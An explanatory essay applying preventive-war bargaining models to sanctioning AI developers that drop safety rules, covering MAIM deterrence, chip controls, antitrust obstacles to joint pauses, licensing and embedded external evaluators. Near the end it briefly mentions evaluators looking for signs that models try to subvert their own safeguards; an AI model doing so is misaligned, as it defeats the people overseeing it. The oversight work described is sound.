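A regulator that expects its sanctions to stop working in 3 to 17 months may want to sanction a developer right away, but acting that early risks punishing the wrong one or making large sacrifices to stop something harmless. If the regulator waits, it will know more but have less power to act. Political scientists have studied a similar choice in states that must decide whether to attack a rival while they are still stronger than it.

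### Why a promise isn't enough

Suppose a developer has dropped its safety rules and is pulling ahead. It offers to comply strictly and share its gains starting next year if the enforcer doesn't sanction it now. Both sides would prefer this deal to a fight, which would hurt them both. But next year the developer will be stronger and have good reason to demand better terms, so its promise isn't credible. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive wars, in which a state attacks because its rival is growing stronger.

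This can happen without anyone being mistaken or malicious. In Fearon's model, both states know each other's strength and motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. An enforcer of AI rules might similarly fear having to accept whatever rules the violator prefers.

A rising violator's good behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the standard models predict rising states won't start wars, because peace lets them keep growing. A developer that plans to ignore the enforcer next year would therefore behave as well today as one that means to keep its word. The prediction sometimes fails, though, and Monteiro and Debs cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway.

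### When acting now beats waiting

In Fearon's model, two sides divide one unit of benefits in every period, say a year. The rising side makes a demand, and the other side accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight decides the division permanently. Here the enforcer is the declining side, with probability p₁ of winning a fight now and a lower probability p₂ from next year. Fighting reduces its payoff by c, and each year of delay multiplies a benefit's value by δ, which is less than 1.

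Winning everything for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). Acting now is therefore worth

$$\frac{p_1}{1-\delta}-c$$

If the enforcer waits, the violator will offer it just enough next year to make fighting not worthwhile, so the enforcer's position will then be worth what a fight would be worth. This year, the most the violator can offer is the whole unit. So waiting is worth at most

$$1+\delta\left(\frac{p_2}{1-\delta}-c\right)$$

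The first expression is larger than the second when

$$p_1-\delta p_2 > (1-\delta)+c(1-\delta)^2$$

Fearon writes the condition as δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning. Replacing each with one minus the enforcer's chance gives the version above.

With δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p₁ = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.11:

| Chance of success next year (p₂) | p₁ − δp₂ | Value of acting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Decision |
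| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | act |
| 0.68 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 6.2 | wait |

The two options are equal when p₂ is about 0.66, so a fall of less than five percentage points is enough to justify acting. The cost of acting, c, has little effect because a fight next year would cost just as much, and the violator would exploit that by offering less. Raising c from 1 to 5 only moves the right-hand side from 0.11 to 0.15, and the enforcer should still act if p₂ is 0.60.

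Whether to wait also depends on what the violator concedes in the meantime. When p₂ is 0.68, the enforcer's position next year is worth 5.2 today, so waiting is better only if the violator hands over at least 78% of this year's benefits. If the violator hands over nothing, the enforcer should act now even if its own chances aren't falling.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too quickly, that is, when one side gains more power in a single period than the two sides together save by not fighting. If the enforcer's chance of winning fell from 0.70 to 0.60 in five yearly steps of 0.02, the left-hand side of Fearon's condition would never exceed 0.09, and the violator could offer enough to avoid a fight every year.

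Powell also changes the model so that the declining side proposes the terms and therefore keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. A fight destroys a fixed share of all future benefits. If that share is 10%, and δ and p₁ stay the same, the enforcer should act only if p₂ is below 0.54, instead of 0.66. An enforcer that will still be able to dictate terms next year, perhaps because it controls access to a large market, can therefore wait longer than one that will have to take what it is offered.

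A ratio contest with m = 1 links these thresholds to the growth estimates for AI developers. Suppose the enforcer is a careful developer with a 0.7 chance of success today. If the rule-breaker's growth advantage is 0.075 a year, the low estimate, the enforcer's chance is still 0.68 next year, and waiting is better in both versions. If the advantage is 0.68 a year, the high estimate, the chance falls to 0.54. Acting now is then clearly better in Fearon's version, but the two options are almost equal in Powell's. If the enforcer is instead a regulator that never grows, its chance falls from 0.7 to 0.44 even if the rule-breaking developer only triples each year, and acting now is better in both versions.

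### Where sanctions differ from wars

A war in Fearon's model happens once and settles everything, but sanctions can be partial, and enforcers can lift them or try again. Being able to try again favours an early attempt. Suppose an attempt this year has a 70% chance of success and a second attempt next year has a 60% chance. If the attempts are independent, the enforcer has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

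But a successful sanction is rarely permanent. With δ = 0.9, permanent compliance is worth ten years of benefits, while three years of compliance are worth only 2.7. If sanctioning uses up one year's benefits and has a 0.7 chance of success, the enforcer's expected net gain falls from 6 to 0.9 when compliance lasts only three years. After that, the enforcer would face the same violator again, possibly stronger.

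Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection that commitment-problem theories of war explain why fighting starts but not how it removes the cause. A fine could also leave the cause in place, because the commitment problem returns if the violator pays and keeps outgrowing the enforcer. Slowing the violator's growth would do more, but it could also provoke a desperate response. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American embargo cut off most of its oil.

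Fearon mentions that a rising state can avoid the fight by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, which reduces its rival's reason to attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain something too. A developer might let a third party control some of its chips. That would be more credible than a promise about next year's behaviour, provided the developer couldn't quietly take the chips back.

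### Two nuclear decisions

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. It also argued that an attack after start-up could spread radioactive material over the city, so it believed it had little time left to strike.

Supporters of the attack point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraqi sources, argues that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. It took a slower, harder route, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. Both could be partly right, since the attack may have delayed Iraq while making it more determined. They disagree about what Iraq would have done with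 an intact reactor, which nobody can observe.

The United States made the opposite choice with China. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest in helping. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, which in the model's terms means p₂ would be close to p₁. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

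China didn't use the weapon, kept a fairly small arsenal for decades, and hosted an American president in Beijing in 1972. People who think restraint was right see this as vindicating the study. Critics can reply that China's test encouraged India to build a bomb, that China later helped Pakistan get one, and that its arsenal limits what the United States can do in Asia today. It isn't clear that an attack would have prevented any of this. American analysts had expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest ahead.

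Debs and Monteiro examine that kind of ignorance in an earlier paper, *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that the threat of attack is enough to deter a state from arming if everyone would see it doing so. If states can arm in secret, a worried rival may attack one that isn't arming at all, and this mistake is more likely when attacks are more effective. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. By the same logic, an enforcer with a powerful sanction and poor evidence is especially likely to punish an innocent developer.

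### The case for waiting

Suppose an enforcer suspects a developer of breaking the rules. Stopping a real violator would be worth 10, any sanction costs 1, and punishing an innocent developer does another 4 of harm. A sanction today would stop a real violator with probability 0.7. In a year, an investigation will have established the truth, but the chance of success will be lower and everything will be worth a tenth less. If v is the probability that the developer is guilty, the enforcer should act now when

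$$7v-1-4(1-v) > 0.9v(10p_2-1)$$

If p₂ is so low that a later sanction would not be worth imposing, the right-hand side is zero because the enforcer would do nothing.

| Chance of success after a year (p₂) | Confidence in guilt needed to act now |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 77% |
| 0.30 | 54% |
| 0 | 45% |

These values are only illustrative. In the bottom row, the enforcer loses all power to punish if it waits, but it should still wait unless it is at least 45% sure that the developer is guilty. The required confidence is lower if the enforcer can reverse the sanction when the developer turns out to be innocent. For example, if the harm from a mistake is 1 instead of 4, the threshold in the first row falls from 77% to 57%.

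The enforcer may also be unsure whether the forbidden conduct is dangerous. If it isn't, early punishment only causes the over-regulation found in the race model. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) could make preventive action seem urgent to leaders, or discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

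Early punishment can also provoke retaliation, as heavy first-round punishment seemed to do in the laboratory. Publicly committing to a deadline is risky too. If an enforcer announces that it will start punishing violations in twelve months, a violator whose relative strength doubles every four months can start in secret that day and pass the recovery limit for 80% compliance before anyone acts. A slower violator has a year to hide what it is doing. Iraq's switch to a secret programme after 1981 suggests that hiding is a natural response to demonstrated threats as well as announced ones.

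Waiting is worthwhile only if the enforcer learns something in the meantime. In the calculation above, it gets a definite answer after a year. If it learned nothing, it would face the same doubts next year with a weaker sanction. An enforcer that chooses to wait should therefore already have inspectors, access to the developer's records, or some other way of finding out.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

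Governments find this choice hardest when dealing with one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and that the threat could deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field.

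The argument begins with a commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They expect the largest shift in power to come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. This recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which would be the kind of sudden change that makes bargaining fail in Powell's model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory directly and similarly concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

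Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a rival's project beforehand, even if the rival hasn't broken an agreed safety rule. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) nevertheless treats MAIM as a possible way of enforcing restraint, since countries might police themselves to avoid provoking a rival, and suggests that such a regime may arise by default.

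#### Can rivals see enough?

Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is trying to build superintelligence. Or it might overlook a new model design that is hard to detect because it needs few chips. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 reportedly surprised senior American officials, although they had followed China's AI industry for years.

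The commentary also argues that progress could be too fast for spies to report and could be spread over many laboratories. Spying would add to the tension, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too. Each side might then expect an attack and try to strike first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

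Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their proposals include inspections and regular talks about which activities would provoke a response, and these should reduce mistakes. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the remedies would be in place in time. Inspections require cooperation between states that don't trust each other, although Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give those states a reason to cooperate.

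Researchers also disagree about how fast a recursion would be. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that it could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, detecting a recursion would take longer than the recursion itself, and the states would have to agree on an earlier warning sign. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that as a fallback.

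#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it has little reason to stop. If success would be worth 10 and sabotage works 90% of the time, continuing is still worth 1 on average, while stopping is worth nothing.

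Hendrycks and Khoja respond that trying is expensive because a state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection. In the example, protection costing more than 1 would make trying not worthwhile. But if sabotage worked only half the time, protection would have to cost more than 5, so their response depends on sabotage being reliable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress and describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford is also sceptical of the scheme.

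States would find restraint more attractive if it were mutual. A state that stops when its rival also stops loses a project but gains some safety, whereas a state that tries and fails may get neither the project nor the safety. MAIM would therefore deter better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a threat alone. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to agree, since they describe the more stable forms of MAIM as including verification and enforcement.

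They also argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That is thin evidence, because states may have had other reasons not to try. But when a line is vague, violators don't know exactly how far they can go or how long they have.

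#### How large would the shift be?

Fearon himself argues, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AGI won't let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or protect itself perfectly against them. Even a much richer and better-armed state, he argues, couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. If he is right, p₂ wouldn't fall sharply for states with nuclear weapons, and the case for attacking early would be much weaker than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies.

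But leaders act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could motivate an attack even if the breakthrough is a fantasy. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, identifies leaders' beliefs as central among the variables that affect this risk. Policy experts therefore face a dilemma, according to the newsletter Import AI, because convincing politicians that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely.

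The collection also contains opposing views about how fast to develop AI. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, so fast, open development might be safer than a slow, secretive race. For an enforcer, this implies that openness might be worth more than delay. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners, which gives enforcers more reason to sanction developers who drop their safety rules to get ahead.

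#### Developments in 2026

In their 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones (Vogt and Kollars, *Data Center Warfare*, 2026). In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That war had many causes, so we can't conclude from it that sabotaging an AI project would lead to escalation, but the comparison that MAIM's supporters chose is no longer reassuring.

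In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes. It suggests that if China were about to achieve AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the recommendation as widely criticised and warns of escalation.

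The preventive-war formula gives little support to such strikes. It assumes that fighting has positive value for the side that starts it. With δ = 0.9 and a 0.7 chance of success, that assumption fails once c exceeds 7, meaning losses equal to seven years of everything at stake. The losses from a nuclear exchange would be far greater. A strike could be rational only if leaders thought nuclear retaliation was very unlikely, and critics of MAIM doubt that anyone could judge this reliably in a crisis.

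Some of those critics have proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the model, greater resilience raises p₂ directly, and an enforcer that will be nearly as strong next year as it is today has much less reason to act early. However, resilience protects only the state that invests in it, and it wouldn't prevent a rival that had dropped its safety rules from causing an accident.

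### Questions for a decision-maker

The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **What did the target do, and how sure is the enforcer?** If it probably hasn't broken a rule, the enforcer should investigate and go no further for now. It should write down its level of confidence before discussing the closing window, since urgency makes weak evidence look stronger.
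2. **When is the next realistic chance to act, and how much less likely would success be by then?** A small or gradual decline favours waiting. The estimate should rest on how the violator's strength affects this particular sanction, because a developer can triple its revenue without becoming any better at resisting a ban.
3. **Will the target give up something now that it can't easily take back?** Control over some of its chips counts. A promise about next year doesn't.
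4. **Is there a smaller or reversible sanction that would stop the growth while the enforcer learns more?** If so, the enforcer can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent penalty.
5. **How would the target respond?** It might retaliate, hide its work or speed up. If the response could be violent, the enforcer should compare the worst plausible cost with everything it hopes to gain, and not only with the cost of acting later.
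6. **What would success change?** If the violator would be outgrowing the enforcer again within a year, the enforcer needs a plan for that year before it starts.
7. **If the enforcer waits, what will it learn, and which observation will make it act?** It should agree on the answer with its partners in advance. It can tell violators what conduct will bring a sanction without telling them how long they have.

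## Choosing sanctions that keep pace with a growing violator

Some sanctions lose their effect more slowly than others as the violator grows. The five-developer example provides a baseline for comparing them. If 80% of actors comply and relative strength doubles every year from equality, an ordinary sanction reaches the recovery limit after 26 months and the deterrence limit after 48.

### Penalties that grow with the violator

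A legislature can tie fines to turnover, as in Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, or to the profits of the violation, which Virginia is demanding over Grok. Both designs try to keep the sanction force γ constant. Suppose one succeeds, so that γ stays at 0.8, while the punishment cost λ still rises as 0.1ρ. The compliance threshold becomes

$$x^* = \frac{2\rho+1}{2\rho+16}$$

This stays below 1 however large ρ gets, so the deterrence limit disappears. The recovery limit remains, but it moves much further away:

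| Share complying | Recovery limit if γ falls with ρ | Recovery limit if γ stays at 0.8 | Months to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.4 | 7 | 15 and 34 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 29.5 | 26 and 59 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 67 | 32 and 73 |

At ρ = 29.5 an enforcer would have to give up almost three times its own safety contribution to punish one violator, which it probably wouldn't do. But the fine could cover this expense. The model measures γ against the violator's size and λ against the enforcer's, so in the enforcer's terms a fine of 0.8 is worth 0.8ρ and the enforcer gives up 0.1ρ to impose it. An eighth of the fine would therefore be enough at any relative strength. However, an agency funded by fines may pursue the richest targets and the easiest cases instead of the most dangerous ones, a common complaint about American police forces that keep the property they seize.

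A penalty tied to gains requires an estimate of what the developer would have earned if it had followed the rules. Measuring the gain in days might be easier. If a violation saves 25 days and enforcers catch half of all violators, a 50-day suspension cancels the gain on average. This holds at any steady growth rate, because each day of delay cancels a day of lead. But the enforcer needs the power to suspend the developer's work, including its private research. A company that keeps training new models while its products are off the market might lose very little.

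California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests how far an enforcer will go against companies it depends on. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and asked the court to stop the conduct and award damages, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The case could still end in a settlement too small to matter much to OpenAI. If the largest developers regularly settle for a smaller share of their turnover than small ones do, penalties aren't keeping pace with developers' growth.

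### Cutting off chips, computing and money

An enforcer can instead withhold something the violator needs in order to grow. This lowers the growth advantage g, but it works only if there are few suppliers and the enforcer controls them. Advanced AI chips nearly meet these conditions, because a handful of companies design them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Money is easier to replace. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, but those companies can build the same data centre with Chinese or Gulf money.

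The target also starts looking for substitutes as soon as the supply stops. Suppose withholding initially removes a fraction b of the growth advantage, and the violator replaces half of what it is missing every h years. Its growth advantage after t years is then

$$g(t) = g\left(1-b\,2^{-t/h}\right)$$

The restriction can't delay either limit by more than bh/ln 2 years, however long it lasts. If b is one half and h is two years, that maximum is about 17 months. In the example, the recovery limit moves from 26 months to 38 and the deterrence limit from 48 to 62. Withholding inputs therefore gives the enforcer a limited amount of extra time, which is useful if the enforcer has a plan for it.

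The US chip controls have followed roughly this course. After Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a version for China that stayed just inside the limits. Washington banned the H800 a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had enough of them to train its V3 model, which used about 2,000. The controls did have an effect. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

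A more recent substitute is the rival's own models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the benefit of computing power it never had. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts Chinese laboratories only months behind American ones and says that distillation is reducing the American lead. This doesn't prove that chip controls failed, because nobody knows how large the lead would be without them. But an enforcer who restricts chips and leaves access to models open has left a large loophole.

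The price of smuggled chips would be a useful sign of whether a restriction is losing its effect. While they sell for far more than the normal price, the restriction is still hurting the target. If the premium disappears, or if the target turns down chips it is allowed to buy, the target has probably found an alternative. It may also turn them down to protect its own chip industry. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. When a target protects its industry this way, the restriction has helped create a competing supplier, and the enforcer can't use the same sanction again.

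A cloud company could cut off a domestic developer's computing power within hours. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. These companies would share any losses they imposed on the developers they invested in, so a government would probably have to order them to act.

### Pooled enforcement, and what happened to Antigua

Small enforcers could combine, which should reduce λ if the theory of coordinated punishment is right. Suppose combining keeps each enforcer's cost at 0.1 however strong the violator becomes. The recovery limit then moves from 26 months to 38, but the deterrence limit stays at 48 because γ is still falling.

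Antigua's dispute with the United States shows what can happen to an enforcer that has the law on its side but no partners. The Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people had built an online gambling industry that served many Americans. In 2003 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American laws against cross-border betting. The WTO's Appellate Body largely ruled in Antigua's favour in 2005, and a WTO panel found in 2007 that the United States had still not complied.

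Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the United States argued for no more than $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, or about one part in 700,000 of American output. Tariffs would have been pointless because Antigua bought less than 0.02% of American exports, and its own consumers would have faced higher prices. The arbitrators let it suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead.

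The WTO gave its final authorisation in January 2013, and Antigua planned to sell American films and music without paying the owners. US officials warned that this would only hurt Antigua. Antigua never carried out the plan, and more than ten years later it was still asking for a settlement. In the model's terms, γ was almost zero and Antigua had good reason to think that λ was large.

When the United States announced in 2007 that it would withdraw its WTO commitment on gambling, it owed compensation to every member that lost by the change. It reached deals with the EU, Japan and Canada, all of which were powerful enough to hurt it. A large AI developer could similarly settle with the governments of the biggest markets and ignore everyone else, so coalition members need to agree beforehand that none of them will settle alone. Separate deals are also the clearest sign that joint enforcement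 is failing.

As a remedy, Mexico proposed in 2002 that countries be allowed to trade their retaliation rights. A small country could sell its right to one with a large enough market to use it. Kyle Bagwell, Petros Mavroidis and Robert Staiger later analysed an auction of such rights. They found that a right could go unsold even when several countries valued it, because each might hope to benefit from another's retaliation. If the violator could also bid, it always bought the right and retired it, but the injured country would at least receive some money.

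Governments never adopted the proposal, and it would have solved only part of Antigua's problem. A buyer would have gained the right to do $21 million of damage a year, because the arbitrators based the amount on Antigua's losses. Trading a claim makes punishment more likely but not larger. If a runaway AI system damaged hospitals in a small country, that country could sell its claim to the EU, which might collect by restricting the developer's access to European customers. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI. To deter a large developer, the claim would also have to reflect the violator's gains, not only one small victim's losses.

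### When joint punishment is itself illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, is another obstacle for American developers who want to punish a violator together. Section 1 of the act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason, but condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

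Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause in AI development might be illegal per se, because it looks like competitors agreeing to limit their output. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

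| Version of the scheme | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- |
| each developer decides for itself whether to pause | low, because there is no agreement |
| each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| developers sign a formal agreement with one another | high, possibly illegal per se |

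The measures that would enforce a pause, such as verification and penalties for defectors, would also be the best evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A developer that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damages, so a cautious lawyer would advise against joining the pause.

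Joint boycotts carry a similar risk. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It had its own inspectors, hearings and fines. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal and objected, among other things, to a private group setting up its own tribunals. Later decisions softened the law on boycotts, but laboratories that jointly cut off a rule-breaking rival would still be acting much as the Guild did.

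The uncertainty already seems to affect what developers do. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, possibly because they feared antitrust scrutiny, according to Lawfare. In comments to US regulators, ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in 2026 but were unsure how much they could legally share.

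Lawyers have suggested ways around this. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that if a professional body for AI developers banned its members from building unsafe systems, a court might at least apply the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors and could use it to clarify what is allowed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks policy can allow safety cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law.

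Those principles matter here because three leading laboratories with the power to declare a fourth unsafe and cut it off could use that power against any promising newcomer. An exemption for joint sanctions should therefore require someone other than a competitor to decide who has broken the rules.

### Triggers and licences fixed in advance

Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. But he considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Lawmakers would have to define the threshold and find someone independent to measure it.

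A trigger could also help with reluctant enforcers. If they punished only 31% of violations, like the weak players facing strong partners in the 2015 experiment, the recovery limit would arrive after 19 months and the deterrence limit after 28. A trigger that made every sanction automatic would return the limits to 26 and 48 months. The trigger raises the average γ because fewer violations go unpunished, but it doesn't make individual sanctions stronger.

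Making the trigger fully automatic is difficult, as the EU's rules on budget deficits show. They set a limit of 3% of GDP, and eurozone governments that stayed above it could be fined. In November 2003, a year after the EU had started proceedings against Portugal, finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany. The EU changed the default in 2011, so that a fine recommended by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. But the Commission still had to choose to punish a government, and in 2016 it recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal.

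A licence goes further because the developer can't proceed until it has permission. The developer has to supply any missing evidence and wait if the regulator does nothing. This suits a weak regulator, provided it has enough staff to read the applications. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, proposes mandatory vetting of the most powerful American models before release. Vetting is currently voluntary, and he considers the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, too small for systematic work. Anthropic took in more than that every three hours, on average, in the second quarter of 2026. An underfunded licensing office would either hold up safe models for months or approve everything.

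Developers are asking for something similar in principle. Lehane wants governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Companies have already set such limits for themselves, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A legal threshold would be harder to drop, though developers could still lobby for exceptions. Warning signs for an enforcer would include officials raising the threshold shortly before a large developer reaches it, or granting waivers mostly to the largest companies.

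A licence that applies only at release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model still under test. To cover such cases, the licence requirement has to apply during training, when only people inside the company can see what is happening.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Putting independent evaluators inside a developer is the most direct way to shorten the detection delay. An undetected violator's strength grows by a factor of e^{gD} over a delay of D, and halving the delay reduces that factor to its square root:

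$$e^{gD/2} = \sqrt{e^{gD}}$$

Early detection helps most against the fastest-growing violators. Suppose a violator starts as strong as its enforcers and its relative strength, ρ, doubles every four months. Cutting the delay from 11 months to five and a half lowers ρ from 6.7 to 2.6 and the share of compliers needed for recovery from 91% to 54%. If ρ doubles only once a year, the same cut lowers ρ from 1.9 to 1.4 and the required share from 39% to 26%.

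Outsiders used to test mainly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

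The two companies have since acted quite differently. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require them to redact narrow categories of information but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Organisations in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval before they publish.

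OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

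Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

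Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who depends on staff to point out blind spots will learn less if staff fear losing their jobs for it.

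GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after the pledges, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. The OpenAI pilots cover a much shorter period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a scale from audits over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception, and the pilots are closer to the limited end. A developer could behave well for six weeks and then change its practices.

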